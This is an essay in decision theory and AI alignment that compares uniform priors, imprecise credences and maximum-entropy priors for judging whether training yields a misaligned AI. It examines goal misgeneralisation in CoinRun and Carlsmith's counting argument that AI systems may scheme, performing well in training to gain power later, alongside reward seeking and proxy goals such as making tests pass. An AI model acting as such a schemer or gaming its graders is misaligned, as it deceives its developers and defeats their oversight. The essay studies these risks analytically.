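# Imprecise credences versus uniform priors for representing ignorance about AI goals

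## What is unknown about the goals that training instils

Developers of modern AI systems do not write goals into them. They take a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable parameters, set it tasks, score its behaviour, and run an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), that nudges the parameters to raise the score. When the score is a reward for actions in an environment, the method is called reinforcement learning. The resulting system behaves well on its training tasks, but how it will behave elsewhere is much less certain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for policymakers, states that developers can neither fully predict nor fully control a trained model's behaviour. It calls a model misaligned if it has acquired goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

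In this literature, a goal is whatever a system's behaviour steers towards across many situations, including ones that never appeared in training. A goal is training-compatible if it would have produced the behaviour that training rewarded, regardless of what it produces afterwards. Many goals are training-compatible, and most of them are not what the developers intended. Whether this makes misalignment probable depends on how one turns ignorance about the learned goal into degrees of belief. A uniform prior spreads belief evenly over the possible goals, while imprecise credences represent the ignorance with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one.

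### The agent that was meant to collect a coin

The standard illustration comes from the video game CoinRun, on which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

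Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of a game level, and it learned to do so reliably. When they moved the coin to random accessible places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new conditions keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They distinguish it from an ordinary failure of capability, in which the system does nothing sensible.

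"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between them. Another goal, "go to the tall wall that faces left", also fits the training levels, and the researchers could favour "go right" over it only after running further experiments.

A success rate can make an agent seem to have learned more of the intended goal than it has. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, since a coin often lies in the path of anything heading right. Avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the remaining few points.

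When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coin over only the rightmost fifth of the level in training, and their agent then handled coins placed anywhere in the level. The original training levels did leave the goal ambiguous. Countless odd rules would also have fitted the slightly varied levels, but training did not produce one of those.

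Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that goal misgeneralisation requires. Training must be varied enough to give the agent robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. They think almost every real problem meets both conditions, but stress that the two are not sufficient. Whether the agent learns the proxy depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals *may* result in goal misgeneralisation, but neither the lemma nor the two conditions give its probability.

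### The strict and the hazy counting argument

A counting argument starts from the premise that most goals compatible with training are misaligned, and infers that the trained AI is probably misaligned, or worryingly likely to be. Most later discussion focuses on the version in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which is about scheming, a narrower category than misalignment.

Carlsmith studies schemers, which are AIs that understand they are in training and perform well there in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. He compares them with three other kinds of model that could also earn high reward. A "training saint" pursues what training rewards. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" values the reward itself, within the stretch of activity that training scores. A "misgeneralised non-training-gamer" pursues something else that correlated with reward, without thinking about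 the training process. The coin agent is a primitive example. All four kinds can be misaligned. Even a training saint can be, because developers may reward the wrong thing. Misalignment could therefore be likely even if scheming is unlikely.

The strict form of his argument has four steps.

1. Models other than schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. If training rewards gold coins, a saint has to value gold coins, a misgeneralised model has to value something that tracks them closely, and a reward seeker has to value reward.
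2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. It might value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since each gives it a reason to perform well now and gain power later.
3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming would serve those long-term goals, and Carlsmith has doubts about that. For instance, training might keep changing a model's goal even if the model plays along, in which case playing along would not protect the goal. The word "more" in the third step is imprecise. The space of possible goals looks infinite, so the comparison strictly needs a measure, which is a rule for how large each region is, rather than a count.

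He declines to take the fourth step. The kinds of model differ in ways that may matter to training, and the count does not reflect those differences. In his analogy, Bob has gone out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio may hardly matter, and someone who does not know his tastes might prefer to divide their belief among cuisines rather than individual restaurants.

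He also gives a toy calculation, which assumes that there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he says is made up, and that one step of gradient descent can at least halve the range of remaining goals. A hundred steps of pressure against schemers would then cancel the imbalance, and a very large training run may contain more than a million steps. The calculation shows that even a very lopsided count of goals settles little if training pushes the other way, but it gives no reason to think that training does.

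Carlsmith does accept a looser form of the counting argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid schemers. The number of goals still matters in this version. He would not reason the same way about a model that performs well because it wants pay rises for the laboratory's staff, since that is one peculiar goal among very many. But he does not convert the number into a probability. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", says it moves him anyway, and describes it as a step towards agnosticism about what SGD favours. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. This estimate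 reflects all the considerations in his report, and he says he pulled it from his gut.

Both forms of the counting argument also apply to misalignment in general. In the strict form, someone counts the goals compatible with training, finds that most are misaligned, and expects training to produce a misaligned one. In the hazy form, someone notices that many of these goals are misaligned, knows of no bias in training against them, and worries that training will produce one. The general argument does not depend on scheming being a good strategy for every long-term goal, because proxy goals and reward seeking also count as misaligned. Like Carlsmith's version, it still requires a reason for moving from the number of goals to a degree of belief.

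### Two readings of "probably misaligned"

"The trained AI is probably misaligned" can be a claim about training. On this random-draw reading, training selects a goal at random from the space of possible goals. If the training run were repeated many times, the share of misaligned systems would roughly match the share of misaligned goals in that space.

Taken that way, the claim fits the evidence badly. Langosco and colleagues found the same misdirected behaviour across several training runs that differed only in their random seeds, the arbitrary numbers used to start each run. A uniform draw from a huge number of possibilities should not keep giving the same result. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a similar argument using a network that other researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers. The training set held 992 of the 100 million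 possible sums. Among all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also gets at least half of the remaining sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. A uniform draw from these functions would almost never yield a network that can add, yet trained networks do generalise to sums outside the training set.

That example concerns functions in general, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied goals directly, using small mazes. They trained 108 agents to seek an object of a given colour and shape, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then had every agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. The training reward did not constrain these choices. Yet in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple score for each object correctly predicted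 which one an agent would pick more often. This coherence alone is compatible with training selecting goals at random, since each agent could have drawn a coherent goal. Random selection makes it harder to explain why shape tended to matter more than colour, and why a preference formed in the first stage of training persisted through the second.

On the other reading, "probably misaligned" is a claim about what someone should believe if they do not know which goals training favours. A gambler who knows that a die is loaded, but not which way, has no reason to bet on a six over a three. Similarly, one can accept that SGD strongly favours some goals over others and still not know which. To the extent that results from a maze apply to frontier systems, experiments like those of Brown and Young are evidence that should change the claim, but they do not refute it. Brown and Young write that a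 predictive understanding of how unintended behaviour arises in such systems is still lacking.

Carlsmith describes two readings of the strict argument. Someone making it may assume that SGD mimics a uniform distribution over models (the random-draw reading), or may admit that SGD favours some models and, "knowing nothing else", treat each as equally likely to be favoured (the ignorance reading). Belrose and Pope state the principle behind the argument as a rule about the outcomes of a random process, which suits the random-draw reading, though they also reject the rule as a guide to belief. The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses the phrase "an argument from ignorance" and, though critical of such arguments, allows that they should leave people at least uncertain. The choice between a uniform prior and a set of credences arises only on the ignorance reading, because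 if training were known to draw models uniformly at random, the odds would be known too.

### Credences, priors and credal sets

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the standard view, a rational person's credences form a single probability function. Each claim gets one number, and the credence that one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their individual credences. A prior is the set of credences someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the set they hold afterwards. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, writes the posterior as P(H | E), the probability of a hypothesis H given the evidence E.

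The prior matters so much here because of a small piece of arithmetic. Let *g* and *h* be two goals that the trained system might have, and let E be its record of good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule gives

P(*g* | E) / P(*h* | E) = [P(E | *g*) / P(E | *h*)] × [P(*g*) / P(*h*)].

If both goals would have produced the record with the same probability, the first factor on the right is 1, and the ratio of the credences does not change. Someone who began by thinking "get the coin" twice as likely as "go right" will still think so after a million flawless training levels. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation includes this dependence on the prior. To infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, they multiply how well each reward function fits the behaviour by a prior over reward functions.

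One source of priors is the principle of indifference, which gives each of *n* possibilities a credence of 1/*n* when there is no reason to favour one over another. Philosophers have long disputed the principle, partly because the credences it assigns depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

A credence of 0.5 can reflect ample evidence or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of two coins. One is known to be fair, and a hundred tosses have come up heads about half the time, so the credence that it will land heads next should be about 0.5. The other has an unknown bias, and nobody has seen it tossed. Nothing favours heads over tails, so the principle of indifference also gives 0.5.

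A credal set distinguishes the two. It is a set of probability functions that together represent one state of belief. The encyclopedia entry compares it to a committee in which each function is one member's opinion. Every member gives heads a probability of 0.5 for the fair coin, but for the unknown coin the committee has a member for every value from 0 to 1. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For heads, both are 0.5 with the fair coin, but they are 0 and 1 with the unknown coin. People who hold beliefs of this kind have imprecise credences.

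The set contains more information than the interval. A probability function in the set that assigns 0.3 to heads must assign 0.7 to tails, so every function in the set assigns probability 1 to the unknown coin landing heads or tails, even though the set does not constrain the probability of heads alone. Whether the unknown coin calls for such a set is contested, since a defender of single probability functions can answer that 0.5 is the noncommittal credence.

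### A running example with 1,000 goals

We can compare these treatments with the same numbers in an invented case. A company trains an AI system to maintain its customers' software. Exactly 1,000 goals are training-compatible, and they fall into four kinds, which roughly match Carlsmith's.

| Kind of goal | Number | Example | Why it leads to good behaviour in training | Nearest kind in Carlsmith |
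| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 10 | Keep the software working as customers want | That is the task | Training saint |
| Proxy for the intended goal | 90 | Make the automated tests pass | In training, the tests passed only when the software worked | Misgeneralised non-training-gamer |
| Reward or approval | 100 | Get high marks from the graders | Good work earned high marks | Reward-on-the-episode seeker |
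| Unrelated long-term aim | 800 | Fill as much storage as possible with digits of pi | Good behaviour now keeps open the chance to pursue the aim later | Schemer |

The ten aligned goals differ only in details the company would not mind. The other 990 count as misaligned because each would at some point lead the system to act against the company's intentions. This would happen when the system can make a test pass without a repair, when a grader is easy to fool, or when the system has enough freedom to start computing digits of pi. Of these 990, 800 would lead to scheming, assuming that scheming would be worthwhile for every long-term aim.

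The figures are illustrative round numbers, not estimates. A real list might be far more lopsided or have no definite length, and a real system might mix several motives, whereas the system in the example has only one of the 1,000 goals. In the example, each goal would also have produced the training record with the same probability, so the record cannot shift credence from one goal on the list to another. The company knows the table and the record, but not which goals its training process favours or how strongly.

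## Spreading credence evenly over the possible goals

Someone who knows the table of 1,000 goals, but not which of them training favours, can turn the table into credences by dividing the possibilities into *n* cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out. They then give each case a credence of 1/*n*. If the system is aligned in *a* of the cases, the credence that it is aligned is the sum of the credences of those cases, *a*/*n*.

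The credence in alignment depends on how the possible goals are divided into cases. If each goal is its own case, 10 of the 1,000 are aligned and the credence is 0.01. If the cases are the four kinds of goal, one of the four is aligned and the credence is 0.25. If the only cases are "aligned" and "misaligned", the credence is 0.5.

| Cases given equal credence | Aligned | Misaligned | Scheming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
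| 1,000 single goals | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 4 kinds of goal | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aligned, misaligned | 0.50 | 0.50 | Not settled |

In the last row, the credence in scheming depends on how one divides the 0.5 for misalignment. It is about 0.40 if one spreads the 0.5 evenly over the 990 misaligned goals, and about 0.17 if one spreads it evenly over the three misaligned kinds.

So the odds that the trained AI is misaligned are 99 to 1, 3 to 1 or even, depending on how the goals are grouped. One cannot consistently hold two of these views, because spreading credence evenly over the kinds spreads it unevenly over the goals. Each aligned goal gets 0.25/10, or 0.025, while each unrelated long-term aim gets 0.25/800, which is one-eightieth as much. Stranger partitions widen the range. Listing the ten aligned goals separately and grouping the other 990 together gives alignment a credence of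 10/11, about 0.91. Grouping the aligned goals together and listing the other 990 separately gives it 1/991, about 0.001. Nobody would defend either partition, but the principle of indifference gives no reason to exclude them, and neither does the training record, which fits all 1,000 goals equally well.

### What counts as one possibility

The principle of indifference is still hard to give up. Novack defends it in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, while granting that many people think counterexamples refute it. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), Michael Huemer says it is close to true by definition if a probability measures how much reason one has to believe something. He adds that it assumes reasons come in amounts.

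A defender of the principle can deny that the reasons balance in every row of the table. Someone who knows that 990 of the goals are misaligned seems to have a reason to favour "misaligned" over "aligned", so the principle would not apply to that pair. Novack reports that Roger White defends the principle in this general way, but Novack finds the defence unsatisfactory. Applied to the table, the defence also assumes that single goals are the right things to count.

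Sometimes it is obvious which possibilities to count. The University of Leeds' *Justified belief and possible worlds* uses the example of a roulette wheel, which everyone would divide into its 37 pockets. Huemer imagines a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. The chance that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. Hardly anyone is tempted to reason instead that the card is a three, a four or something else, which gives a four 1/3, and that a four is either a club or not, which gives the four of clubs 1/6.

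Smithson's *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* offers a rule that would explain why. "Not the three of clubs" covers 51 narrower possibilities, each as specific as "the three of clubs", so the two do not deserve equal credence. Indifference should apply only to the most specific possibilities at a given level of description, or to groups that contain equal numbers of them. The four suits meet this condition, but the four kinds of goal in the table do not, and neither does "aligned or misaligned", so on Smithson's rule the company should use 0.01.

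A deck comes divided into 52 cards, but nothing in a neural network comes labelled as one goal, so an even spread depends on how someone lists the goals. Suppose someone splits each of the ten aligned goals into 100 versions, which differ in the order of repairs or the layout of the code. The list grows from 1,000 entries to 1,990, of which 1,000 are aligned, and the credence in alignment rises from 0.01 to about 0.5, although the system has not changed. Splitting the long-term aims too could bring the figure back down. To prefer the original list, one needs a standard for when two descriptions pick out different goals, and the credence then depends mostly on that standard.

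### Bertrand's chord

The difficulty remains when the possible goals form an infinite space rather than a list, which is probably the realistic case. In a continuous space, one spreads credence evenly along a scale, and there is usually more than one scale to choose from. Smithson recounts Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If credence is spread evenly over the side lengths, the credence that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2. The same cubes have faces with an area under a quarter of a square foot, and if credence is spread evenly over the areas, the credence in getting one of them is 1/4. The results differ because, when the length L is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the area L² falls below *a* is √*a*, whereas it would be *a* if the area were uniform.

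The best-known case is Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is drawn at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choose the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
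- Choose a radius at random, then a random point along it, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The sides of the triangle lie half a radius from the centre, so the chord has to fall closer in than that. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The point now has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

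The 2026 forum post that described counting arguments as arguments from ignorance starts from this puzzle. It concludes that "random" means nothing until we specify how the chord is chosen, and makes the same complaint about goals. A future AI system will be very complicated, and describing it by a space of possible goals projects it onto something much simpler, as a map-maker projects the globe onto paper. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the small share of the space that friendly goals seem to occupy could likewise be an effect of the projection.

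That shows how a share could mislead, but not that this one does. The three answers to Bertrand's question differ, but none exceeds 1/2, so someone who trusted all three methods equally, and no others, could still say that the chord has at most a 1/2 chance of being longer than the triangle's side. Similarly, if every sensible way of describing the possible goals gave the aligned ones a small share, it would matter little which description was right.

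### Counting the ways of counting

A commenter on the post replied, roughly, that one could spread one's uncertainty over many different spaces, and that minds that value human happiness take up little room in almost all of them. The commenter added that making such minds common would require putting a lot of specific information into the description of the space. The post's author answered that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and is open to the same objection.

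This reply is right about the word "almost". Saying that almost all goal spaces are mostly unfriendly requires a measure over goal spaces, and choosing that measure raises the original problem again. But the commenter also had an argument that needs no such measure, because it looks at specific spaces. In one, an idealised agent called AIXI gets its values from a random string of bits, with shorter strings more likely. The commenter would bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that the agent does not end up devoted to building anime cat-girls, because nobody gets that goal without putting it into the weighting. In another, the cases are all the possible settings of an enormous neural network. Some fraction of these would be superintelligent, and he thought a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

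The author conceded that network settings were a more reasonable place to start, then offered a parallel from biology. He supposed that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, since most would produce something like a blob of brain. Yet animals with the intelligence of a mouse commonly have legs, because natural selection does not pick DNA sequences at random. Carlsmith makes the same point with cars. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories build working cars, so the argument that the target is narrow is incomplete until someone explains why the selection applied will be too weak.

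The legs example shows that a small share of the possibilities does not justify a confident prediction. It is a weaker objection if the even spread of credence is only meant to represent ignorance. Someone who knew about the DNA sequences but had never heard of natural selection would have given legs a low credence, which would have been mistaken but perhaps not unreasonable. The author also does not claim to know that training favours friendliness as evolution favoured legs. He says nobody knows how hard it is to make a selection process in which not killing people is the usual outcome.

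The two ended the exchange closer than their opening positions suggest. Giving what he described as the first figures that came to mind, the commenter put the chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10<sup>9999</sup>. He raised it to about 20% for a network built on a model pretrained on human data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. Nearly all of the final figure comes from beliefs about training. The author allowed that a count is some evidence, and that it should move people less the further it is from how the systems are made. He would not put even odds on questions about which he was deeply ignorant, and the commenter challenged this with a bet.

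The running example supports the commenter less than his own cases do, because alignment is not improbable under all three of its obvious partitions. One of them gives it a probability of 0.5. He could object that "aligned or misaligned" is a bad partition because it singles out a property that people happen to care about. That objection is sensible, but it again requires a view about which partitions are good.

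### The argument that networks must overfit

Belrose and Pope rejected the whole procedure in February 2024. They began with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. To generalise, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it has not seen. So more networks overfit than generalise and, other things equal, SGD should produce one that overfits.

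People once reasoned this way about machine learning models. Belrose and Pope recall a standard example from a 2006 textbook, in which infinitely many polynomial curves pass through any set of points and almost all of them are useless for predicting the next point. Before deep learning took off, researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than data would overfit. The same reasoning implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse with suitably scaled settings.

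Networks can represent the bad functions, so we cannot save the count by ruling those functions out as unrepresentable. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks fit the training examples almost perfectly but scored less than 53% on a two-way test, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training with SGD found a network that scored 98.5%. Many of the bad networks lay close to the good one in parameter space.

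The error in the parody is older than neural networks. The 100 million four-digit sums each have 19,999 possible answers. If every function that fits the training examples is equally probable, each answer to an unseen sum is equally probable too, so the examples are irrelevant to any sum outside them. The network would get about 5,000 of the remaining sums right by luck.

Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with 1,000 ravens, of which someone has seen 100, all black. If ravens can only be black or white, there are 2<sup>900</sup> ways to colour the rest. With equal credence in each, it is practically certain that some raven is white. Huemer calculates the probability for the next observation. With equal credence in every sequence of *i* outcomes, each sequence has a probability of (1/2)<sup>*i*</sup>, so after *i* black ravens the probability that the next one is black is (1/2)<sup>*i*+1</sup>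 / (1/2)<sup>*i*</sup>, which is 1/2 however large *i* is. With equal credence in every *proportion* of black ravens, the probability is (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), or 0.99 after 98 black ravens. The choice of partition therefore determines whether past observations affect the prediction.

This is awkward for anyone who defends the figure of 0.01 by saying that we should always count the most specific possibilities. That policy makes learning impossible when applied to ravens or sums. Smithson accepts this implication for induction and concludes that the principle of indifference supports scepticism, if it supports anything. Anyone who accepts counting arguments has to explain why specific goals are the right unit to count when specific functions are not.

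In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the count should be over programs, where simpler functions take up more of the space because more programs compute them. Such a count predicts that networks generalise, and he thinks it still favours schemers. But it weights functions and goals by simplicity instead of spreading credence evenly over them.

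Another commenter pointed to a difference between the parody and the original argument. Ordinary testing exposes an overfitted network because it fails on new examples, but a schemer passes because it has worked out that giving the right answers serves its aim. Networks' ability to generalise to new sums therefore shows that SGD does not draw functions at random, but does not directly show that SGD avoids schemers. The commenter thought that this kind of scheming was far beyond the agents in CoinRun, and agreed that a counting argument has negligible force if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

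Belrose and Pope then blame the principle of indifference itself. They write that it seems right for coins and dice only because people make them to behave that way. Even there, it fails if one describes the outcomes differently. A die in the air can have any orientation, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner. And if the only cases are that something happens or does not, the principle gives everything a probability of 50%. They cite Huemer's remark that the dominant response to such paradoxes is to declare the principle false.

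Weatherson (2005) argues in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that indifference principles tend to lead to incoherence in paradoxical cases, and, separately, that adopting one usually means confusing uncertainty with risk. The second objection would apply even if everyone agreed to count the 1,000 goals one by one. An even spread gives the company, which does not know how its training process determines the goal, the same credences as a company that knows a fair lottery determined it.

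### Indifference about what explains the rest

Huemer restricts the principle rather than rejecting it. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, he proposes spreading credence evenly only at the most explanatorily basic level. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier events than later ones, and parts than wholes. If B holds in virtue of A, then A is more basic than B.

In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that holds only red, blue and green ones, then sets a lamp to on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The marble's colour explains the state of the lamp, so Huemer's rule spreads credence evenly over the three colours and gives "on" 1/3. Spreading it evenly over "on" and "off" would give 1/2. In another example, someone has put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible states, of which 100,000 are painful. The brain's feelings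 depend on its physical state, so the rule spreads credence evenly over the physical states and gives pain 0.025. Spreading it evenly over "in pain", "in pleasure" and "neither" would give 1/3. Most people will think that the rule gives the better answer in both cases.

Huemer's view matters here because it could separate the counting argument from its parody. If a system's goal explains its behaviour, spreading credence evenly over goals might be legitimate even though spreading it evenly over behaviours is not. Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's view, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it. They call the assumption this requires "goal realism", and argue against it in case their general attack on indifference does not persuade readers.

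Their alternative is that talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour. On this view, a trained network is a bundle of habits that different situations set off, and people may or may not find it useful to describe it as pursuing something. A separate slot for a goal, with a general engine to achieve whatever the slot contains, would take a lot of resources for training to build. Even a system with an explicit objective need not pursue it in any broad sense. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. Asking for more plans would turn up ones that fool the scorer, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than make the planner plot against the hospital's lawyers.

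Carlsmith replies to this part that he has not seen much reason to accept Huemer's rule, so he is not sure how much it matters whether goals satisfy it. He does think that explicit goals explain behaviour in an ordinary and robust way, as when he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems are goal-directed only in some thinner sense.

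In the running example, Huemer's rule at first supports spreading credence evenly over single goals. A system has a proxy goal in virtue of wanting, for example, the tests to pass, so the specific goal is more basic than its kind, and more basic than its being misaligned. Alignment then gets 0.01. But the goal is itself explained by the bias of the company's training process towards some goals over others, so indifference should apply to the possible biases instead. If training favours one of the four kinds and the company has no idea which, alignment gets 0.25. If it favours particular goals regardless of kind, alignment gets 0.01 again.

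So the rule moves the problem to a deeper level, where the partition is no easier to choose. Smithson makes this criticism of Huemer's proposal in general, arguing that it can rank levels of explanation but cannot choose among partitions of the same level. Huemer allows that the probabilities may be indeterminate where neither description is more basic. He also suggests that people who do not know what the basic level is use the deepest one they are aware of and revise if they discover another. Anyone reasoning about SGD knows that a deeper level exists but does not know how it works.

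### The restaurants and the suspects

Carlsmith's main reply defends the hazy counting argument rather than the strict one, which he had already declined to endorse. Belrose and Pope had said that their criticism covers both, since one could equally say that there are "lots of ways" to overfit and that overfitting therefore deserves substantive weight. In the comments under their essay, Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob, this time specifying that his town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing only that Bob ate out on Saturday, Carlsmith has a "hefty" credence that Bob had Chinese food, and would find it odd to be confident that he went somewhere else.

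He reaches this conclusion without assuming that Bob picks restaurants at random. An even spread over restaurants would make the probability about 0.91, an even spread over cuisines would make it 0.33, and "hefty" fairly describes anything in between. He grants that the probability would not be hefty under some partitions. The probability of scheming in the running example also depends on the partition. It is 0.80 and 0.25 under the table's first two partitions, and 0.40 and 0.17 under the versions that start from "aligned or misaligned". None of these is negligible, though only the first makes scheming more likely than not. A contrived partition that treats all 800 schemer-like goals as one case and lists the other 200 singly would make the probability 1/201.

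Carlsmith then supposes that Bob wanted an outing the previous week, in a town with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. A hazy count of the options would have given the cinema a lot of weight, but Bob went golfing. Carlsmith sees little reason to think this makes Chinese food much less likely on Saturday. In the analogy, Bob's golfing corresponds to SGD's failure to overfit. Carlsmith says that substantial credence in overfitting would have been reasonable before the evidence came in, and that someone who knew all about the paradoxes of indifference but nothing about machine learning should not have been very surprised if networks had overfitted.

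Networks' failure to overfit counts against scheming only if training favours some property that generalising networks have and schemers lack. Carlsmith asks what that property is. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but whether it favours schemers is disputed. Behaving the same way on new data does not qualify, because a schemer pursues the same aim throughout.

Carlsmith also asks more generally why people should spread their credence evenly when they have little evidence. Suppose one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, or someone wakes up in one of a thousand white rooms. Almost everyone wants to spread their credence at least roughly evenly over the suspects or the rooms, though no one has built a device to make them equally likely, as people build dice. If the principle of indifference is simply false, something else must explain why that is sensible. Telling people to use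 all their evidence does not explain why so little evidence should lead to a nearly even spread. Carlsmith would find the critique more persuasive if Belrose and Pope could explain such cases and show why the explanation does not extend to schemers.

One of the two answered that the murder case has to be settled by decision theory, by comparing the policies that an actual detective might follow. That is only the start of an account, and Carlsmith says that his own argument is unfinished too. His cases also differ in how clear the options are, which he does not dwell on. Everyone agrees on what counts as one suspect or one room, so it is clear what to spread credence roughly evenly over. Restaurants are less clear, because Bob may choose by cuisine. With goals, people disagree about what counts as one goal, whether training selects by kind, and whether there are discrete goals to select.

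The paradoxes and the parody together defeat the strict argument by showing that a count of goals yields no particular probability until someone has chosen a partition, and that training is nothing like a draw from all the functions that fit the data. They do not show that scheming is improbable. Belrose and Pope conclude that the credence in scheming arising spontaneously should be very low, "perhaps 0.1% or less", but refuting an argument for a high credence does not justify a low one, so the 0.1% needs its own support. They sketch some, including a claim that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Carlsmith agrees that this sort of evidence, if it holds up, should quickly outweigh anything a count suggests.

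Carlsmith's own figure of about 25% doesn't depend on counting either. He reached it by judgement, though it happens to equal an even split over his four kinds of model. The figure is conditional on the model being goal-directed, understanding its situation, being somewhat better than human, and having trained on varied, long tasks in the real world. The 0.1% figure has no such conditions. If both figures are about a single future system, and scheming requires everything on Carlsmith's list, they are consistent only if the system has less than about a 0.4% chance of meeting those conditions.

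## Using maximum entropy to choose the prior

The principle of indifference gives no guidance to a company that knows something about which goals its training process favours. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule that uses such partial knowledge. Under this rule, the company expresses what it knows as constraints on its credences and adopts the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy them. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes describes this distribution as the one that "assumes the least" about the unknown quantity.

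Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For credences *p*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *p*<sub>n</sub> it is

H(*p*) = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>,

and its unit is the bit. Certainty has an entropy of 0, a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads has about 0.47 bits, and a fair coin has 1. Over *n* cases the maximum is log<sub>2</sub> *n*, which only the even spread reaches. For the company's 1,000 goals that is about 9.97 bits.

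Which prior has the maximum entropy depends on whether one sums over individual goals or over the four kinds of goal. A prior that gives each kind a probability of 0.25, spread evenly within the kind, has an entropy of 8.53 bits over individual goals. This is lower than the entropy of a uniform prior over individual goals, so the first prior seems to assume more. But if one sums over the four kinds, the first prior has the maximum entropy of 2 bits and the uniform prior has only 0.97 bits, so the uniform prior seems to assume more.

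A more general formula makes the standard explicit. It includes a base measure μ, which gives each possibility a weight:

H<sub>μ</sub>(*p*) = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log (*p*<sub>i</sub>/μ<sub>i</sub>).

This is entropy relative to μ. Its negative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far *p* departs from μ. Entropy relative to μ reduces to the ordinary formula when every possibility has weight 1.

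Suppose there are no constraints, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1. Since the natural logarithm of *x* is never more than *x* − 1,

Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log (μ<sub>i</sub>/*p*<sub>i</sub>) ≤ Σ (μ<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>) = 0,

with equality only when *p* and μ are the same. So without constraints, maximum entropy returns the base measure. With equal weights on a finite list, it repeats the even spread and depends on the partition in the same way. Constraints then move the credences away from the base measure by as little as possible. Jaynes accepts this. He writes that the measure is, up to a constant factor, the prior that describes complete ignorance, and that the principle is not a full solution until something determines the measure.

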